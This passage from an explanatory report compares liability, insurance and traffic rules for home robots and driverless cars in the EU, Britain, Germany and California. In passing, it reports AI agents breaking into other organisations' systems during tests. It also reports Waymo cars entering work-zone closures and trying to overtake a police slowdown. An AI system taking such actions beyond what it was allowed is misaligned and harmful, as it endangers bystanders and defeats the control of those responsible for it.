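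The proposal would have been more useful to people the product liability rules don't cover. The dentist could have used the presumption in a negligence claim against the maker, because the proposal also covered damage to businesses. The presumption could also have helped someone suing a property manager who ran robots in several buildings.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The debate resumed in October 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, including one that would cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. *Is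 Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin.

The AI Act sets rules for companies and penalties for breaking them, but it does not give people a right to compensation for an injury or a damaged home. The new product liability rules fill much of that gap for consumers. The case for another law is therefore stronger for harm to businesses and harm during testing, before a product is on the market, than for damage to a neighbour's ceiling.

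### How contracts shift the cost

A contract can change who finally bears a loss through an *indemnity*, a promise to protect another party from certain claims. Boston Dynamics and its customers indemnify each other against certain third-party claims over its inspection robot, Spot.

Under clause 9.1, Boston Dynamics covers claims for harm caused exclusively by defects in the robot, meaning faults in material or workmanship that materially affect how it works. This cover is reduced to the extent that the customer was negligent or used the robot outside its specifications. Under clause 9.2, the customer covers other claims for injury or damage caused by its use of the robot, except to the extent that Boston Dynamics was negligent or broke the law.

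Clause 9.1 applies only if a defect "exclusively" caused the accident, but many robot accidents have several causes, such as a weak grip, a wet handle and an unwise schedule. If the defect was only one of them, the customer may have to pay unless the customer can show that Boston Dynamics was negligent. A badly designed retry rule might not count as a fault in "material and workmanship".

The company's terms also cover a subscription that uses weather forecasts to schedule the robot's work. Customers who buy it acknowledge that forecasts can be wrong and that users should regularly check local conditions and adjust the schedule. They are therefore paying for automatic scheduling that they are still expected to check.

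Suppose the forecast misses freezing rain, and Spot slips on an outdoor staircase and injures a visiting driver. Under the terms, falls caused by the robot's surroundings are not defects, so clause 9.1 would probably not protect the customer. The warning concerns damage to the robot, but Boston Dynamics could use it to argue that the customer should have checked the weather. If the driver sued Boston Dynamics, the company could ask the customer to cover the claim under clause 9.2.

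Clause 10.2 caps what Boston Dynamics owes the customer, including under its indemnity. The cap is the price of the robot involved or everything the customer paid the company in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If a customer paid $100,000 for one robot and nothing else that year, and a defect in it caused $500,000 of damage, the indemnity would leave $400,000 uncovered.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for its household robot, NEO, limit the company's total liability to the customer's deposit, as far as the law allows. The deposit was $200 when orders opened. These terms cover the period before a sale, when the customer doesn't have the robot yet. Buyers must agree to separate Terms of Sale when they purchase, so the pre-order cap is a poor guide to what 1X would owe after an accident.

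None of these clauses binds the neighbour or the injured driver, because neither agreed to them. Clause 10.1 of the Spot terms excludes liability for indirect losses even to "any third party", but a contract between two companies cannot remove a stranger's rights. Otherwise, a maker could avoid paying bystanders by getting its customers to accept a cap.

The EU Directive goes further by protecting the buyer too. A maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability under the Directive towards any injured person, including an owner whose floor is ruined. The neighbour can therefore collect the full amount from the maker. Companies can still agree on who reimburses whom, so the maker can then try to recover the amount from a supplier or business customer.

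### Insurance

In practice, the neighbour would probably start with their own home insurer. If the policy covers water damage, the insurer pays for the ceiling and can then take over the neighbour's claim against the owner or maker, which the Directive explicitly allows. That claim may lead to a long dispute between two insurance companies over the log.

The owner's liability insurance may cover the neighbour's claim if the owner was negligent and the policy does not exclude robots. If the owner did nothing wrong, the insurer may refuse to pay because the owner is not legally liable for the damage. The maker's product liability insurance would then matter more.

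Insurers have little experience with humanoids in homes, and none would cover the one Genatowski lived with. The new law adds uncertainty for businesses too. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns German insurance brokers that their business clients may not be fully covered.

Average claims understate the risk of insuring robots that share software, because one fault can affect many of them at once. If each robot has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $10,000 flood in a year, an insurer needs $50 per robot to cover the expected claims, before its own costs. With 10,000 robots, it collects $500,000 a year. But if a bad update causes floods in 5% of those homes on one morning, the insurer owes $5 million, or ten years of expected claims. It could limit this risk by requiring the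 maker to release updates to a few hundred robots first.

The Directive does not require makers to carry insurance. If a young robotics company goes bankrupt after its robots cause many floods, the people affected could recover little of the compensation they are owed. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they do not have to. A simple remedy would be to require makers to prove that they are insured before selling robots that can open taps or use hobs.

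### Making the robot a legal person

Another proposal is to make the robot itself liable. Companies are already *legal persons*, which means they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status in the long run for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. As "electronic persons", they would have to pay for any damage they caused.

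Letting a neighbour sue the robot itself for damage could make claims simpler. Compensation would come from the robot's own fund or insurance policy, and the owner, the maker and the AI supplier could argue afterwards about who should top up the fund. There would also be a defendant when a robot had learned from so many sources that nobody could trace the fault to one company.

A robot has no money unless a person or company supplies it. If the law requires a fund or insurance, it can require the owner or maker to provide it directly, and a neighbour whose property is damaged would be just as well protected. The robot does not need legal personality for this, just as people can insure their cars without the cars being legal persons.

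Legal personality could leave the neighbour worse off. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in a 2017 article that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability. A maker might put $2,000 in each robot's account and argue that its liability ended there. After a $10,000 flood, the neighbour would be $8,000 short, and the maker would have less reason to fix the retry rule. Courts sometimes hold people liable when they use a company to avoid their debts, but the neighbour would have to pay for that lawsuit too.

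The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks. A company acts through people, who can go to prison for fraud or lose their jobs. Taking money from a robot does not make it more careful unless its engineers have designed it to respond to the loss.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018. In 2020, the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, and proposed instead that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and carry insurance. The American states of Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. A neighbour in either state would have to seek compensation from the people and companies behind the robot.

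## How traffic law replaces the absent driver

Traffic law places most duties on a driver, who must obey the signs, watch the road and stop after a crash. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. The department wrote on Facebook that its citation books had no box for a robot, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

Great Britain, Germany and California have each written rules for driverless cars that are far more detailed than the law on any home robot. Two hypothetical cases show how the rules differ. In one, a car makes an illegal U-turn and harms nobody. In the other, it hits a cyclist and breaks the cyclist's leg.

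### Great Britain: a company that answers for the driving

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching in case they need to step in. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

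Every authorised vehicle has an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that is accountable for how the vehicle drives. SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains that this will be the car's developer or perhaps its software supplier, never the individual user. The company must ensure that the vehicle still meets the standard after the sale, including after updates.

While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge*, someone who could take control but isn't driving. They generally commit no offence through the way the car drives. They still have a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured, and must take over if the car gives them proper warning. A licensed operator must oversee any car travelling without a user-in-charge.

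The user-in-charge would not be held responsible for the U-turn. The government could fine the company or order it to correct the fault. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, the government could also change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after any traffic infraction. Withdrawing it over one U-turn would be excessive, but every car running the same software might make the same turn.

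The injured cyclist would claim from the car's insurer. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes a further remedy, the *redress notice*. If a company breaks a requirement of the scheme and road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance", the government can order the company to put things right. This might help drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, few of whom would sue.

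The government can demand information from the company and the operator, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, examine incidents to prevent new ones and do not assign blame.

Much of this has not yet been implemented. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. A separate part of the Act lets ministers permit driverless passenger services before then.

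### Germany: maker, keeper and technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, allows cars at what SAE would call level 4 to drive in approved areas with nobody at the wheel. It divides the driver's work among three parties.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker | Assess the risks, protect the car's electronics against attack, supply a manual and training |
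| Keeper | Maintain the car, store its data, make sure that someone supervises it |
| Technical supervisor | Approve or reject manoeuvres the car proposes when it is stuck, switch off its self-driving system if necessary, contact the passengers if it stops |

The *keeper* is the person or company that uses the car on their own account and controls its use. For a robotaxi, this is usually a fleet company. The *technical supervisor* must be a human with suitable training, such as an engineer or certified technician. They don't have to watch the car constantly, because it must detect its own limits and reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody helps.

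The U-turn shows a weakness in this design, because there may be nobody to fine if the car chose the turn alone and the keeper had maintained it properly. The law doesn't treat the supervisor as the driver, so the supervisor would risk a fine only for breaking one of their own duties, for instance by approving an obviously illegal turn. The authorities can still act against the car's permits, since a car must be able to obey traffic law unaided to qualify for one.

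The cyclist is in a much stronger position. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries it causes in operation, even without fault, unless an extraordinary outside event caused them. For autonomous driving, the law doubles the usual caps on this liability, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property. Insurance is compulsory and must also cover the technical supervisor. The cyclist can claim directly from the insurer, which can try to recover the cost from the maker.

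Germany also has the clearest rules on data. The car's keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, the car has a crash or near miss, it swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or something else disrupts its operation. This data includes the car's position and speed, the state of its software, the weather, connection delays and any commands sent from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand it, and so can an injured person who needs it for a claim.

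With an equivalent right, the neighbour in the tap case could have asked for the robot's log without first persuading a court that the claim was plausible. But the list of triggers would have to include failed chores, because the robot did not collide with anything or call a supervisor.

### California: a notice without a fine

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets out the steps:

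1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
3. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has asked for a priority review because the driving looked dangerous.
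4. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The San Bruno officers could now cite Waymo for the U-turn, but the notice would not directly cost it anything. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing, notes that the rules set no penalty for a notice and leave it unclear what the DMV will do with one.

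Waymo's cars do, by contrast, often get parking tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, puts the fines at $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. A Waymo that stops in a tour bus bay can therefore cost the company more in fines than one that makes an illegal turn in traffic.

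It is not publicly clear how many notices police have issued. According to the Assembly's briefing, police need not send the DMV a copy of a notice and have no obvious way to check that the company did, so the DMV relies largely on the company to report its own offence. In early November 2026, a Waymo appeared to try to overtake Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell reported the incident, and it is unclear whether it issued a notice.

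The DMV's power to restrict a company's operations has had far more effect. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which was so drastic that in 2023 it negotiated a voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet instead. It can now limit how many cars a company operates, or where, when, and in what weather they drive.

On 11 November, the DMV used this power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and that the Interstate 280 incident also contributed to the ban. The DMV had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May, and concluded that the problem had come back.

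Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway service in other states too, although the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with Waymo's June recall report, which Potter says described its cars entering closed work zones more than a dozen times.

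California has no equivalent of Britain's insurer or Germany's keeper, who would pay for the cyclist's broken leg without a dispute over fault, so the cyclist would have to sue for negligence or product liability. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to show that it could pay a judgment through insurance, a bond or its own funds, and state law sets the amount at $5 million.

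The same rules require a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must report the crash to the DMV. The cyclist would normally get the data through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. After a notice, the DMV can request video of the traffic stop and a record of the car's speed, braking and steering. It can also send what Inside Global Tech, a law blog, calls "Preliminary Information Notices", which require answers about violations or risky behaviour.

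IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes SB 1246, a California law under which a company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The law also introduces requirements for remote drivers and local support staff in 2028.

### The three designs compared

| Question | Great Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the U-turn? | The authorised company | Possibly nobody, unless the supervisor or keeper broke a duty | The manufacturer |
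| What can happen to them? | A fine, an order, or loss of authorisation | A fine for breaking a duty, or action against the car's permits | No set fine, but the DMV can restrict operations |
| Who pays the cyclist first? | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | Whoever the cyclist successfully sues, unless they settle |
| Must the cyclist prove fault? | No | No | For negligence, yes; for a defective product, no |
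| Who must hand over data? | The company and the operator, to the government | The keeper, to the authority and the injured person | The manufacturer, to the DMV |
| Status in December 2026 | Full scheme due in 2027 | In force since 2021 | In force, with notices since July 2026 |

Germany protects victims best but has difficulty dealing with offences that hurt nobody. British law covers both, at least on paper. California has the weakest compensation rules of the three, but its regulator has shown that it can suspend a dangerous function while the rest of the fleet keeps running.

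### Delivery robots

Laws written specifically for pavement robots already exist, especially in the United States. Virginia passed the first state law in 2017, and many other states followed. These laws are short because a machine the size of a picnic cooler moving at walking pace can do less harm than a car.

Florida's law is typical. It requires a robot to obey pedestrian signals, give way to pedestrians, have brakes, and carry a plate with its operator's name, contact details and a unique number. Whoever owns and operates the robots must have at least $100,000 of liability cover for the whole fleet. In Texas, the business that runs a robot counts as its operator when assessing compliance with traffic law, and a customer does not become the operator by ordering a delivery. Washington State requires a person to control or monitor each robot.

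In Japan, delivery robots that travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour have legally counted as pedestrians since April 2023. Their operators must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before putting them into service.

If a delivery robot in Texas crossed against a red signal, the business operating it would be legally responsible. If the robot knocked over a pedestrian, the victim would usually have to prove negligence or a defect, though the robot's plate would at least show whom to sue. The insurance coverage is low. Treating a single broken hip in an American hospital could use up much of the $100,000, which may have to cover hundreds of robots.

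### What could move into the home

The British distinction between cars with and without a user-in-charge would suit home robots well. An owner who is in the next room and able to respond resembles a user-in-charge. When the owner goes to work, nobody fills that role, and under the British model someone else would have to take over the owner's duty before the robot could start its run.

In the tap case, this would have sent the alert to a licensed operator, probably the maker or a company it had hired, which would have had to deal with it at 10:09 while the owner was busy. The owner would not be to blame for how the robot watered the plants, as long as the schedule stayed within the robot's operating limits. They would still be responsible for what they controlled, such as installing safety updates.

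Under German law, the owner's insurer would pay the neighbour quickly, whether or not anyone was careless. But the keeper's other duties under that law are suited to an organisation with a workshop and trained staff. Few households could inspect a humanoid before every working day or employ an engineer to supervise it, so the maker would have to take on those duties, along with the duty to store data.

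California's power to restrict one function may be the easiest part to copy. After a few floods, a regulator could bar robots running version 5.1 from using taps until the maker had fixed the retry rule, while still letting them vacuum. The regulator would first need to hear about the floods. California now requires companies to report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven away by a person, and to say how long it was stuck, what the company tried, and whether several of its cars stopped at once. Similar reports of taps and hobs left on could reveal a bad update within days.

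Police notices would work badly for household robots. An officer can see a car make an illegal turn, but nobody sees a robot in an empty kitchen, and a plumber who comes later sees only the water. Housework also has no published code like the one for traffic, so no rule limits how long a robot may leave a tap running. Somebody would have to write such rules before a company could break them, or use the vaguer standard of a careful and competent housekeeper.

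Farm robots are heavy enough to kill, but they mostly work on private land, where traffic law often doesn't apply. In 2015, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the keeper's strict liability after a tractor-drawn hay rake lost a part in a field and the part damaged another farm machine, because the tractor was working the land and not taking part in traffic. Strict liability might also not apply if a weeding robot injured a walker on a footpath, even though the walker has no more connection to the robot than a cyclist has to the car that hits them.

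### Licensing, registration and insurance

The road rules depend on three older institutions. Licensing keeps unfit vehicles and operators off the road, registration links a number plate to someone who can be traced, and compulsory insurance pays the victim even if that person can't. A home robot generally has none of these. Product safety rules may apply before it is sold, but they don't license anyone to run it while its owner is out.

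The costs below are rough estimates for a maker with 10,000 humanoids in use. They reuse the earlier figure of $50 a year per robot in flood claims.

| What is missing | Assumption | Cost per robot per year |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The same fee as for a drone in the United States, $5 for three years | Under $2 |
| Compulsory insurance | $50 in expected claims, with two-thirds of premiums going to claims | $75 |
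| Licence for the model | $4 million for tests and reviews of updates over five years | $80 |
| Licensed operator on call | 20 people on duty day and night, which takes about 100 staff at $60,000 each | $600 |

The total is about $757 a year, or roughly 13% of what a household pays to rent a NEO at $499 a month. Most of that pays people to wait for calls. A maker could cut that cost by building robots that close taps themselves and by limiting risky chores to certain hours. The licence would cost $8 per robot if the maker had 100,000 robots, so a fixed approval fee would favour large companies over start-ups.

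Meeting the full set of requirements for a $1,300 robot mower would cost more than half its purchase price every year, which would make little sense for a machine whose most common problem is getting stuck in sand. Any such law should therefore depend on what a robot can do. A robot vacuum cleaner could be exempt, while a robot that can use taps, hobs or door locks in an empty building would need a registered owner, a named company and insurance.

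Opponents can fairly say that even this borrows too much from driving, which is far deadlier. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, according to the California State Assembly's briefing, and home robots have caused nowhere near that many deaths. Data duties are also more intrusive in a bedroom than on a motorway. If every update needed approval, the fix for a dangerous retry rule could arrive weeks late, so the maker would need to be allowed to release urgent repairs first and submit them for review afterwards.

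The argument for extending the model to home humanoids is that it would protect people who never chose the robot. A downstairs neighbour has no more say over it than a cyclist has over a passing car's software, and at these prices insurance would protect that neighbour for less than $2 a week. But the premium is hypothetical. If insurers refuse to cover home humanoids, as they refused to cover Genatowski's, requiring insurance would amount to a ban. A rule like California's for cars could avoid this, because it lets a maker that cannot find an insurer post a bond or prove that it can pay claims itself.
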